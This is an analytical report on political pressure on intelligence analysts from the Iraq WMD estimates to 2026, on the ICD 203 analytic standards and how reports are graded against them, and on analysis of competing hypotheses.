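In Pillar's account, officials influenced the agencies mainly through their questions. If officials repeatedly ask about links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, analysts will write many papers on those links and have less time for other subjects. Even if each paper is honest, together they make the links look more important and better supported than they are.

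Review of drafts has a similar effect. A draft that suits the policy passes easily, while managers send an unwelcome one back for better sources, softer wording or another round of comments from other agencies. This can change the balance of published work even if nobody inserts a false sentence. Pillar also thought that analysts knew well before the invasion that war was coming and which findings the administration would welcome. He did not claim this explained the whole error. The previous administration and most Western governments had also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and he thought the White House had decided on war for other reasons.

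The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues in *Fixing the Facts* (2011) that leaders are likely to apply pressure of this kind once they have publicly committed themselves to a policy that faces serious opposition at home. They then need the intelligence agencies to appear to agree, because the public assumes that the agencies know secrets and have no stake in the policy. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) summarises this as overselling, in which a leader stakes his credibility on a threat and then needs the analysis to support his claims. Rovner's theory fits the autumn of 2002, when the American and British governments were trying to win over doubtful legislators. Rovner also thinks that pressure did much of its harm later, by discouraging the agencies from reconsidering when UN inspectors returned to Iraq and found little.

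Robert Jervis doubted that politics explained much. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he pointed out that the belief in Iraq's weapons was older than the Bush administration, and that foreign intelligence services shared it, including those of countries that opposed the war. He also noted that the administration pressed hardest on al-Qaeda, yet the CIA declined to find a working alliance with Iraq. If analysts were inclined to give way, they should have done so there. The dissents in the NIE also weaken the political explanation. The head of Air Force intelligence disputed the judgment about the drone even though he belonged to a Pentagon whose leaders strongly favoured war.

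Jervis's comparison is good evidence that analysts could resist pressure. It is weaker evidence about the weapons judgments, because analysts already believed what officials wanted to hear. Slight pressure toward that conclusion would have met no resistance and left no evidence. The foreign services' judgments were not fully independent either, since allied agencies exchange reports and the Americans had received Curveball's from one of them. Jervis himself accepted that the political climate discouraged critical thinking and probably contributed to the agencies' excessive certainty.

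Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued similarly in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007). He thought analysts were right to conclude from Iraq's record that it probably had weapons, but should have made clear how little direct evidence they had. He was also wary of accusations of politicisation. According to Curlee, Betts thought analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of it when they simply dislike the other side's conclusions.

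Cirincione collected some of the best evidence that analysts anticipated what policymakers wanted from the commission's own report. A senior intelligence officer told the commission that the Energy Department's position, which rejected the tubes as evidence but accepted that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, had "made sense politically but not substantively". An analyst said that the department had not wanted to deny the revival just before a war. These are two people's opinions of the department's motives, and it did have other reasons, though weak ones. But its agreement that the programme had been revived gave the majority an ally with expertise in centrifuges.

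The commission also described two CIA analysts who went to Iraq after the invasion and later had to leave their unit. One had come to doubt Curveball, and the other wanted the agency to reassess its claims about chemical weapons. The first analyst's office director accused him of "making waves" and being biased. At the time, the agency was worried about how admitting error would look to its own leaders and to "downtown", meaning the White House. The commission called this bad management, but it looks at least as much like managers anticipating policymakers' reactions. It happened after the invasion, so it cannot explain the NIE.

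The approach of war probably made analysts more willing to drop a caveat and slower to reopen a question, and it gave doubters another reason to keep quiet. But analysts did not get their belief in Iraq's weapons from the White House, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than many critics make.

### What did officials do with the intelligence?

Cheney declared in August 2002 that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, two weeks before Senator Durbin asked for an NIE. Arms Control Today's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* notes that it remains unclear how much, if at all, the NIE influenced officials. If they had already made up their minds, its main use to them was to persuade others.

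The Senate committee's 2008 report compared five major speeches by President George W. Bush, Cheney and Colin Powell with the intelligence available at the time. On chemical and biological weapons, the speeches generally matched what the agencies had written, though the speakers often left out the uncertainty. On the nuclear programme, the speeches matched the view of most agencies, but the speakers did not mention how seriously some agencies disagreed.

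The committee was much harsher about statements on al-Qaeda. It found that the intelligence did not support suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use weapons. It also found that the intelligence contradicted the claim that Saddam Hussein was prepared to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction for use against the United States. Two Republicans joined the Democrats in approving the report. The other Republicans objected that leading Democrats had made similar statements based on the same intelligence.

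Officials therefore exaggerated most on subjects where the agencies had resisted them. On weapons, they mostly repeated the agencies' false judgments and made them sound more certain.

Policymakers also received intelligence analysis from within the Pentagon's policy office. Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the Senate committee's 2004 report had ignored the creation of a separate intelligence cell in the Pentagon and officials' demands for raw intelligence. In 2007, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the policy office under Douglas Feith had given senior officials its own conclusions about Iraq and al-Qaeda without making clear that the intelligence agencies disagreed. The inspector general called this inappropriate, but not illegal or unauthorised. Feith replied that his staff had been criticising the CIA's work, which he said policymakers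 were entitled to do.

### The British dossier

The British government gave its intelligence officials a much more direct role in making the public case. On 24 September 2002 it published a dossier on Iraq's weapons with a foreword by Prime Minister Tony Blair. The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials that approves Britain's intelligence assessments, took responsibility for the text. Its chairman, John Scarlett, oversaw the drafting, and Blair's staff sent him comments.

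The dossier's most famous claim was that Iraq could have some chemical or biological weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. It came from a source of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who was passing on what someone else had told him. British analysts thought it referred to battlefield munitions such as shells. The dossier did not mention this, and some newspapers reported that Iraqi missiles could reach British bases in Cyprus. MI6 withdrew the source's report in 2004.

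A judicial inquiry under Lord Hutton published much of the correspondence about the drafts, which shows how some passages changed. One draft said in its main text that Iraqi forces "may" be able to deploy the weapons in 45 minutes. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, pointed out that this was weaker than the summary, and Scarlett had the sentence tightened. Another passage said that Saddam Hussein would use such weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, saw that this could suggest that only an attack on Iraq would create the danger and asked for a redraft, and the drafters removed the condition. Scarlett rejected other suggestions, and these two changes could be defended as ordinary editing, but both made Iraq look more threatening and neither came from new intelligence.

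Hutton, who was investigating the death of the weapons expert David Kelly, rejected the accusation that the government had put the 45-minute claim in the dossier knowing it was probably false. But he thought Blair's desire for a strong dossier might have "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and his colleagues. In 2004, Lord Butler's review found no deliberate distortion. It judged that the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence and left out the warnings about thin sources, and that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without an explanation of what it referred to. Butler also thought it was a mistake to make the JIC responsible for a document meant to persuade.

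Sir John Chilcot had far more evidence about policy when he reported in 2016, but he too found no sign that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text. He did conclude that Blair had presented the judgments with unjustified certainty. The intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, and Chilcot thought the JIC should have told Blair so.

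### Pressure on analysts since Iraq

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created in 2004 to lead the US intelligence agencies, runs a regular survey on whether anyone distorts or suppresses analysts' work. In December 2015, 40% of respondents at US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, said that someone had tried to do so in the past year. The average across the agencies was 13%, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. About 4,000 people volunteered to take part, including 125 from Central Command, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

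A congressional Joint Task Force found that the command's intelligence was typically more optimistic than other agencies' intelligence and than events warranted. Yet BuzzFeed News' *Pentagon Report* describes the Pentagon inspector general's finding that there was no systematic or intentional distortion. Both findings can be true. If managers expect a campaign to succeed and question only the pessimistic drafts, they will publish optimistic intelligence without intending to mislead anyone, and the analysts who wrote the pessimistic drafts will feel suppressed.

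In 2022, 18% of respondents across the agencies told ODNI that they had experienced distortion or suppression in violation of the official analytic standards. The wording of the question had changed since 2015, so this figure is not evidence of a rise. Not all distortion is political. Nine of the 39 respondents at Central Command reported distortion or suppression in 2022, but only two of the nine said the main breach concerned independence from politics. Four blamed an intelligence officer at another agency or command.

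Barry Zulauf, ODNI's ombudsman from 2018 to 2021, writes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (2021) that politicisation is rare on the whole. He investigated the most serious case of those years, the agencies' work on foreign interference in the 2020 election. Analysts working on Russia complained that managers were holding back reports because consumers did not like them. The Washington Examiner reported in *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* that analysts working on China had played down Chinese influence because they did not want to support President Donald Trump's policies. Analysts who know what a consumer wants can therefore also slant their work against it. John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, released Zulauf's report unchanged and argued in a separate letter that most analysts were understating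 China's efforts.

The clearest recent case of a direct request came in 2025, days after Trump returned to office. The White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua, to invade the United States. Julia Curlee, who passed on the request as a National Security Council official, writes that the question matched almost word for word the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that the administration later invoked to deport Venezuelans. The question was therefore loaded, but the council still answered that Venezuela was not directing the gang.

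Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked the council to "rethink". He argued that sending violent migrants was the act of a hostile nation even if Venezuela's government was not specifically directing the gang, according to a timeline in CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not*. This did not answer the question the White House had asked, though it may be a reasonable view of Venezuela. Kent gave another reason in a 3 April email, quoted by Savage, Barnes and Haberman in *The New York Times*. He wanted some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard and the president). The council kept its conclusion in a new version dated 7 April (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025).

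In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said that they opposed Trump but gave no examples, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump’s daily brief* (2025). The office described the dismissals as part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. The Iraq inquiries looked for documents like Kent's email and did not find any. The email did not change the assessment, but analysts writing the next one know that Collins was dismissed.

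Administration officials say they are correcting an older bias. In July 2025 Ratcliffe, by then director of the CIA, released a review of the agencies' assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. He blamed the agency heads of the time for a politically charged environment, but the assessment's main author denied any interference from above in its findings on Russia (Wiggins, 2025). Curlee, a critic of the administration, accepts that the review identified real problems, including a rushed timetable.

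In February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered 19 CIA products retracted or substantially revised. The president's advisory board had selected them, and the CIA (2026) said they fell short of its standards and were not independent of political considerations. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee, praised Ratcliffe for correcting the record, but Senator Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, objected to a politically appointed body judging analysis (The Signal, *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias*, 2026). The agency did not identify all 19 products, so outsiders cannot check how biased they were.

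In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in *The Atlantic* on the CIA ombudsman's annual survey of staff. The number worried that political influence was undermining objectivity had risen significantly since Trump's return, and some respondents said they felt pressure to reach preferred outcomes. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* reproduces the opening of his article. Respondents were particularly unhappy that Gabbard had revoked the security clearances of more than three dozen current and former officials, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). Harris relied on unnamed people who knew the results, and it is not clear how many employees responded. The figures, which the CIA has not published, would not be directly comparable with the 18% in ODNI's 2022 survey, because worrying about political influence is different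 from having one's own work distorted.

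## What do the post-Iraq analytic standards require, and can reviewers tell whether a report meets them?

The analysts who complained of distortion in ODNI's 2022 survey were reporting a breach of written rules, which Congress had required in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004. The Act, which also created ODNI, was a response to the intelligence failures before the 2001 terrorist attacks and on Iraq's weapons. The 9/11 Commission had recommended putting one director over all the agencies, and the Senate committee had published its findings on Iraq in July 2004. The WMD Commission did not report until after the Act had passed. A Senate staff member who worked on the bill, quoted in Curlee and Feinberg's *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026), said that many people thought the agencies had bent their analysis on Iraq, and that Congress wrote the provisions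 on analysis to deal with that.

Section 1017 of the Act requires the director to make someone responsible for alternative analysis, including red teams, which are separate groups that challenge a prevailing view. Section 1019 requires someone to ensure that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and properly made. That person's staff must also review reports regularly and check whether the writers described the quality of their sources, expressed their uncertainty, separated intelligence from assumptions and considered alternatives. The Senate committee had faulted the Iraq estimate on all of these points. Section 1020 requires an official to whom analysts can take complaints about bias or politicisation.

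ODNI turned these requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in June 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) replaced that text and remains in force, with two later sets of technical amendments. The 2007 directive had eight tradecraft standards. In 2015 ODNI added a ninth, on visual information, and a fixed scale of words for probability. The amendments did not change the standards. One gave the ombudsman a more independent position. The other, apparently from June 2023, requires every agency to train its analysts in the standards each year. Previously, agencies only had to include the standards in their training.

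### The standards in plain words

Under the directive, every analytic product must meet five general standards. Analysts must be objective, which includes knowing their own assumptions, considering contrary information and changing earlier judgments when new developments call for it. They must not shape their work to suit a particular audience, agenda or policy. They must deliver it in time for someone to act on it. They must use all the relevant information available, identify important gaps and work with collectors to fill them. Finally, they must follow nine tradecraft standards, most of which correspond to something that went wrong in 2002.

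| Tradecraft standard | What the writer must do | The Iraq estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe how good the sources and methods are, and which matter most | "Multiple sensitive sources" meant mainly Curveball |
| 2. Uncertainty | State how likely a judgment is, how firm its basis is, and why | The agencies wrote that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons |
| 3. Distinctions | Separate information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong | Analysts assumed that the tanker trucks were carrying chemical weapons |
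| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations | The agencies never examined the possibility that Iraq had destroyed its stocks |
| 5. Relevance | Address the consumer's concerns and the implications | Congress was about to vote on war, so relevance was not the problem |
| 6. Argument | Put a clear main message first, support it, and acknowledge important contrary evidence | An important caveat on the nuclear programme appeared on page 13 |
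| 7. Consistency | Explain how the judgment differs from earlier ones, and point out disagreements between agencies | The agencies recorded dissents, but did not properly explain why the chemical stockpile estimate had grown |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments the information allows, and word them clearly enough to check later | Almost every major judgment was wrong |
| 9. Visual information | Use charts, maps or images where they make the message clearer | Not a cause of the failure |

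Standard 8 differs from the others because it requires accuracy, which an analyst can't simply choose. In practice, it partly means that analysts must not avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, and must be specific about what they expect to happen and when. The DIA goes further, according to *The Limits of Intuition*, a War on the Rocks article by James Kwoun, an Army major assigned to the agency. Its analysts may write that an attack is "likely" but not that it is "more likely", because even a rise from 2% to 4% would make it more likely. They must also assess what people will do, not what those people believe.

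Kwoun uses an invented example to show why standard 3 matters. Analysts know that an enemy has given its upgraded tanks only to elite divisions, and they assume that this is still true. When collectors detect four upgraded tanks, the analysts report that an elite division is arriving. In fact, the enemy has begun giving a few of these tanks to ordinary units. The sighting was accurate, but the commander could not tell that the alarming part of the report was an assumption. The analysts who saw tanker trucks at Iraqi depots made the same kind of mistake.

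The directive lets analysts apply the standards according to a product's purpose and deadline, so a one-paragraph warning needs less explanation than an NIE. Even so, the Army had not adopted the standards when Kwoun wrote. He blamed a belief that they suited only analysts who served senior officials and had plenty of time. He cited a 2018 finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that uniformed analysts at the major military commands were less proficient in tradecraft than their civilian colleagues.

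### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts must express probability using terms from one of two sets. ODNI strongly discourages mixing the sets, and analysts who mix them must explain that the corresponding terms mean the same thing.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
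| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Britain's equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, also has seven bands but leaves gaps between them, so "likely" covers 55% to 75% and "highly likely" starts at 80%. The gaps discourage arguments over which side of a boundary a judgment falls on, but they leave no term for an estimate of 78%.

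Confidence is separate from the likelihood of an event. It describes the basis for the judgment, including the amount and quality of the information, the strength of the reasoning and how well the analyst understands the subject. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give a 50% chance to a coup in a country that the agencies barely understand, but with low confidence. One new report could greatly change the estimate for the coup, whereas one more toss should hardly change the estimate for the coin. A consumer who can wait for better information therefore needs to know how confident the analyst is.

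In 2002 the agencies blurred the distinction between confidence and likelihood. They reported "high confidence" that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons but gave no probability, so a reader could reasonably have taken the phrase to mean that the weapons were almost certainly there. The standards now bar analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

The scale also makes layering easier to notice, if analysts multiply the probabilities. A conclusion that needs three independent assumptions, each 80% likely, belongs in the "roughly even chance" band. But analysts can't use the scale to work out how likely each assumption is. An analyst who wrongly thinks each one is 98% likely will calculate a 94% probability for the conclusion, and can report it as "very likely" while fully complying with the directive.

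### A 2002 judgment rewritten

The agencies judged in 2002 that Iraq had chemical weapons, had restarted production and probably held between 100 and 500 metric tons of agent, much of it added in the previous year. Using what analysts knew at the time, a version that followed ICD 203 might have read:

> Iraq probably still has some chemical weapons that it made before 1991. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests mainly on gaps in Iraq's accounts to the UN and on its record of deception. We have little specific information about current stocks. There is a roughly even chance that Iraq has restarted production. Our confidence in this judgment is also low. Since the spring, satellites have photographed tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq used such trucks to move chemical weapons during the Gulf War, and we assume that it is doing so again. If the trucks have another purpose,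 we have little evidence of new production. We consider it unlikely that Iraq has instead destroyed its stocks and is hiding the fact to deter its neighbours, but inspections of the depots could change our view. In 1999 we estimated the stockpile at 10 to 100 metric tons, and no new information clearly supports a higher figure.

A member of Congress reading this would have learned that the claim about production depended on what some trucks were for, and that the increase in the estimated stockpile did not come from new discoveries. Anyone with the probability scale could also have worked out that the writers saw at least a one-in-five chance that Iraq had no chemical weapons, a possibility the agencies did not mention in 2002.

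The main judgment would still have been wrong, because Iraq had destroyed its stockpile. The probabilities in the rewrite are also only one reasonable choice. An analyst convinced that the trucks carried chemical weapons could have written "very likely" and defended it. Many analysts did not know how much satellite coverage had grown, so they could not have warned the reader about it. The directive requires analysts to disclose the weaknesses they know about and can prompt them to look for others, but it gives them no way to recognise every gap in their knowledge.

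The same limit applies to the other faulty evidence. Standard 1 would have required analysts to say that no American had been able to question Curveball about his claims, which would have helped. But most analysts outside the CIA did not know about the doubts over his honesty, so they could not have reported them. The Army's rocket specialists, who thought the aluminium tubes were unsuitable for rockets, could have explained their reasoning clearly and still not known the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket.

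### How reviewers grade a report

Each year an ODNI group called Analytic Integrity and Standards grades a random sample of the agencies' reports and summarises the results for Congress. Its graders use a 26-page rating scale that ODNI has not made public. Tim van Gelder, of the University of Melbourne's SWARM Project, described the scale in a 2019 blog post. Graders give each standard 0 for poor, 1 for fair, 2 for good or 3 for excellent, and add written comments. Two people grade each report and agree on its scores, and a third checks their work.

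Standard 8, on accuracy, has no numerical score. Reviewers record only whether judgments are unclear, conditional or unconditional. Kevin Riehle, who spent more than 30 years as a US counterintelligence analyst, writes in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025) that the group leaves the standard out of its regular grading because accuracy is so hard to establish. A report can therefore earn excellent grades even if its main judgment is false.

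The agencies run similar programmes of their own. At the DIA, a board picks reports at random every six months and assigns each to two analysts from a division that did not write it. The two analysts score it separately, then resolve any differences between their scores. The agency reports only combined results, so that it can improve training without criticising individuals. These programmes depend heavily on who runs them. When Riehle became responsible for counterintelligence analysis at the Defense Department in 2011, he found a grading programme that nobody took seriously. He revived it using the DIA's method, but it did not last long after he left.

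Van Gelder thinks the scale contains much wisdom about intelligence work, but he doubts that it measures quality well. Some standards combine separate things, so the grader must give one score for describing sources and methods even if the writer describes sources carefully and ignores methods. Other standards overlap, since a sound argument for one explanation usually involves comparing it with others. And if managers add the scores, strengths in minor matters can hide a fatal weakness. A report with no logic could score 0 for argument and 3 on each of the seven other numbered standards, for a total of 21 out of 24.

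His most serious objection is that graders can't tell whether a writer has considered the right alternatives without working out for themselves what those alternatives are, which may take as much effort as writing the report. A tired or inexpert grader will be tempted to check only that a section on alternatives exists. The DIA chooses graders from another division, so they have no stake in the report, but they are also less likely to know the subject. In 2002, a grader who knew little about rockets would have had no reason to question the Army's conclusion about the tubes.

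### Do reviewers agree with one another?

A score means little if another reviewer would have given a very different one. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci, Burgman and other colleagues of van Gelder tested whether reviewers using the ODNI scale gave similar scores. They recruited 15 people in Melbourne who had completed or were working on research degrees in the humanities and had experience marking essays. None had used the scale before. After two hours of training and practice, they spent four working days grading the same 64 reports on their own.

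The reports were answers to four invented intelligence problems that each came with all the information needed to solve it. The writers were junior intelligence analysts, developers of the online platform that hosted the exercise, and people recruited through Facebook. The researchers left out the standard on consistency with earlier reports because there were none.

The researchers measured agreement between graders with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports rather than from differences between the graders. By the convention they used, a coefficient below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good, and above 0.75 is excellent.

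| Number of graders averaged | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.268–0.495 |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.196–0.799 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.416–0.800 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.846–0.936 |

A single grader's score was therefore a poor guide to what another grader would say. Averaging helps because one person's harshness tends to cancel out another's generosity. If *r* is the agreement for one grader, a standard formula predicts the agreement for the average of *k* graders:

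*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.366, this gives about 0.63 for three graders and 0.90 for fifteen, close to what the researchers found. But averaging removes only errors that differ between graders. If all fifteen are impressed by a confident style or share a mistaken belief about the subject, they will agree closely on the wrong score.

The standard on visual information caused the most disagreement. When the researchers dropped it, agreement among three graders rose from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as it would have risen with six graders. For the accuracy standard, graders scored how clearly and conditionally the writers had stated their judgments, not whether the judgments were correct. These scores were only weakly related to scores on the other standards, with a correlation of 0.19, but that doesn't show whether reports that meet the other standards are more likely to be correct.

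Some of the graders later said they felt the scale rewarded writers for putting information under separate headings, even crudely. One pointed out that a report could score well for its clear message without answering the question. Another complained that a writer who stated a probability with no explanation could get a "fair", while one who explained it wrongly lost marks. Analysts who know how the scoring works would have a reason to explain less. This kind of box-ticking is a particular worry with language models, which can easily produce the expected headings and phrases whether or not the analysis is sound.

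ODNI's graders may do better or worse than the volunteers. They have more experience, and they discuss their scores instead of just averaging them. But the reports they grade are harder to judge, because real intelligence problems do not come with all the necessary information. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three graders for each report, and ODNI uses three. The result is encouraging for ODNI's procedure, but it doesn't suggest that a single manager or outside critic can reliably tell whether a report meets the standards.

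Even good agreement among raters would not show that the scale measures quality. According to van Gelder, another study by his group found that scores from the scale broadly matched expert evaluations of the same reports. That is some evidence for the scale, but the experts were the researchers themselves, and nobody had an independent measure of the reports' quality. A later paper, which Riehle discusses, concluded that the ratings are not a valid measure of analytic rigour. Luke Thorburn wrote it with colleagues including van Gelder and Barry Zulauf, the former ODNI ombudsman.

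### Are compliant reports more accurate?

Riehle compares three ways agencies have tried to tell whether a product is good. They can check it against the tradecraft standards, wait to see whether its judgments prove accurate, or ask whether it influenced a decision. He finds problems with all three.

Accuracy seems the most natural test, but agencies have struggled to apply it since long before Iraq. In 1951, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions and counted 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". The committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin and North Korea's invasion of the South, but the count didn't include these failures because the review covered only written judgments. The committee also admitted that it had sometimes worded its judgments vaguely enough to leave a wide margin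 for error.

American officials tried something similar in the 1950s, hoping to calculate a "batting average" for national estimates. Abbot Smith, who later directed the office that wrote the estimates, tried it and concluded it was impossible. Some forecasts had no clear deadline, and for others the information needed to check them never arrived. A warning can also turn out to be false because a government acted on it and prevented the event.

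ODNI still occasionally checks accuracy when an agency asks. In a report released in 2016, it found that 87% of the intelligence community's judgments about the future tested accurate, but only about 56% of those from the Office of Naval Intelligence did. These figures are less informative because the graders considered 45% of all the judgments unclear. Even if every judgment were clear, the accuracy rate would need to be compared with a baseline, because easy predictions can produce a high score. For example, an analyst who predicts every day that a stable government will survive until the next day will almost always be right without telling the reader anything useful.

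Influence on decisions is an even worse measure of a report's quality. In October 1990 the National Intelligence Council predicted that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year and that serious ethnic violence would follow. The estimate was accurate, and Riehle thinks it would have scored well on most of today's standards, but it had little effect on American policy. Senior officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union and Germany, and two of them considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia. Officials may be more receptive to a report that confirms what they already believe, whatever its quality.

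The most important evidence would show whether reports with high tradecraft scores are right more often, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. ODNI has at least some of the necessary data, since it keeps a database of scores and has sometimes checked the accuracy of forecasts. Until someone makes the comparison, the claim that the standards improve accuracy depends on the reasonable but untested idea that careful work leads to better conclusions.

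Mandel and Tetlock (2018) are more critical. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, they argue that the agencies' methods came from the common sense of respected insiders and have little basis in research on judgment. The agencies adopted these methods without systematic testing, they argue, because the insiders had so much authority. They think some practices may even make analysis worse. Training against overconfidence, for instance, could make analysts who were already too cautious more so. This is only a hypothesis, but the risk is real for standards that Congress wrote in response to one prominent case of overconfidence. An analyst who hedges every judgment will avoid repeating the Iraq error, but may also fail to give a clear warning when one is justified.

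### Did the reforms change anything?

John Gentry, a former CIA analyst, asked in a 2015 article whether ODNI had improved American intelligence analysis. Marcoci and colleagues cite him among several critics who think that ICD 203 added nothing new to existing practice. Much evidence supports that view. Curlee and Feinberg point out that the directive's main ideas differ little from those in Sherman Kent's 1949 book on strategic intelligence. The CIA also had a staff evaluating its products by the 1980s. Analysts in 2002 could find plenty of good advice about sources, assumptions and alternatives.

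The best reply to Gentry's article came earlier, from Robert Cardillo (2010), then a senior DIA official. He argued that the reforms had changed analysts' habits by forcing them to "show their work". Analysts now had to cite and describe their sources in a standard way, managers had to answer for the results, and someone regularly checked their work. He admitted that analysts had struggled to meet the standards while keeping their writing clear, but reported that the DIA's scores had steadily improved.

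Gentry and Cardillo could both be largely right. The principles were old, but before 2007 no single set of rules bound every agency, and no central group graded the results for Congress. Curlee and Feinberg, who generally scorn ODNI, concede that common standards helped modestly by making it easier to compare reports from agencies that disagreed. That would have been useful in 2002, when the CIA and the Energy Department were arguing about the tubes.

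The rising scores are weaker evidence, because analysts would score better if they were reasoning better but also if they had merely learned what graders look for. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that tradecraft can become "performative", and Josh Kerbel, whom Riehle quotes, worries that agencies will treat compliance as the whole of quality. Kerbel would rather encourage creative thinking, which he considers at odds with a fixed list of rules. His objection seems overstated in the case of Iraq. Analysts did come up with imaginative explanations for contrary evidence, such as a temporary wall that Iraq had supposedly built to fool satellites, but they rarely checked them.

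### Who decides whether a report complies?

Officials can also cite the standards as a respectable reason to reject analysis they dislike. In August 2025 ODNI announced that Director Tulsi Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast published every four years, and found that it violated tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda. John Ratcliffe gave similar reasons in February 2026 when he ordered the retraction or revision of 19 CIA products. The CIA released three of them, including a 2021 assessment of women's role in white extremist recruitment. Stabile (2026) argued in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* that the 2021 assessment's analysis was strong.

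Either side could be right about a particular report. In the Melbourne experiment, individual graders agreed poorly even on invented problems where they had nothing to gain, which suggests that one reader's verdict is weak evidence. People who care about the political outcome will probably agree even less. A more convincing review would use several graders who did not know which reports officials disliked, and would include comparable reports that nobody had complained about.

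The ombudsman is supposed to give analysts some protection in these disputes. The 2015 version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* gave the job to the head of the group that grades reports. Under the amended directive, the ombudsman must be a senior executive with no other position in ODNI. The ombudsman can also begin inquiries as well as respond to complaints. Analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first, but they can go directly to the ombudsman if they think those procedures will not keep their complaint confidential.

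The ombudsman still reports to a deputy of the Director of National Intelligence. Curlee and Feinberg consider this a serious weakness, because the official who investigates political pressure answers to the people most likely to apply it. They write that Bill Pulte, who became acting director in 2026 after Gabbard resigned, soon fired the head of ODNI's mission integration office, to which the ombudsman reports. He also dismissed at least 21 career staff from the National Intelligence Council. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (November 2026) reported that Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, was struggling to find analysts for the council because the CIA was reluctant to lend them.

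Analysts can also avoid trouble by staying away from certain subjects. Representative Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, told Reuters in November 2026 that there was evidence analysts were hesitating to write about topics they thought might be controversial, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. His party was preparing to investigate the administration's handling of the agencies, so he had a political interest in saying so. If he is right, ODNI's graders would have trouble detecting the problem, because they sample only reports that analysts wrote.

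## Does analysis of competing hypotheses reduce bias?

ICD 203 requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives but doesn't tell them how. Many agencies teach structured analytic techniques for this purpose. These are set procedures meant to expose an analyst's assumptions and the alternatives to a favoured conclusion. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst scores how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. American and British government handbooks promote it.

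Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed analysis of competing hypotheses and described it in 1999, before the disputed assessments of Iraq's weapons in 2002. He thought that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop looking if it does. But much of that evidence would fit other answers just as well, which analysts miss because few people can keep several hypotheses and dozens of reports in mind at once. Psychologists use the term confirmation bias for the tendency to seek, or give too much weight to, support for what one already believes.

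### The eight steps

Heuer's procedure runs as follows:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with a group of analysts who think differently. Keep any that nobody has disproved, even if nothing yet supports them.
2. List the important evidence and arguments, including assumptions and anything that ought to be visible but isn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
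4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Compare the hypotheses by trying to disprove them. The one with the fewest marks against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Recheck the few items on which the conclusion depends, and consider what would follow if they were wrong or deceptive.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
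8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

An analyst following step 1 on Iraq should have listed the hypothesis that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons stocks, a possibility the agencies never examined. In step 6, the analyst would have had to ask how much support the judgment about biological weapons had without Curveball's reporting.

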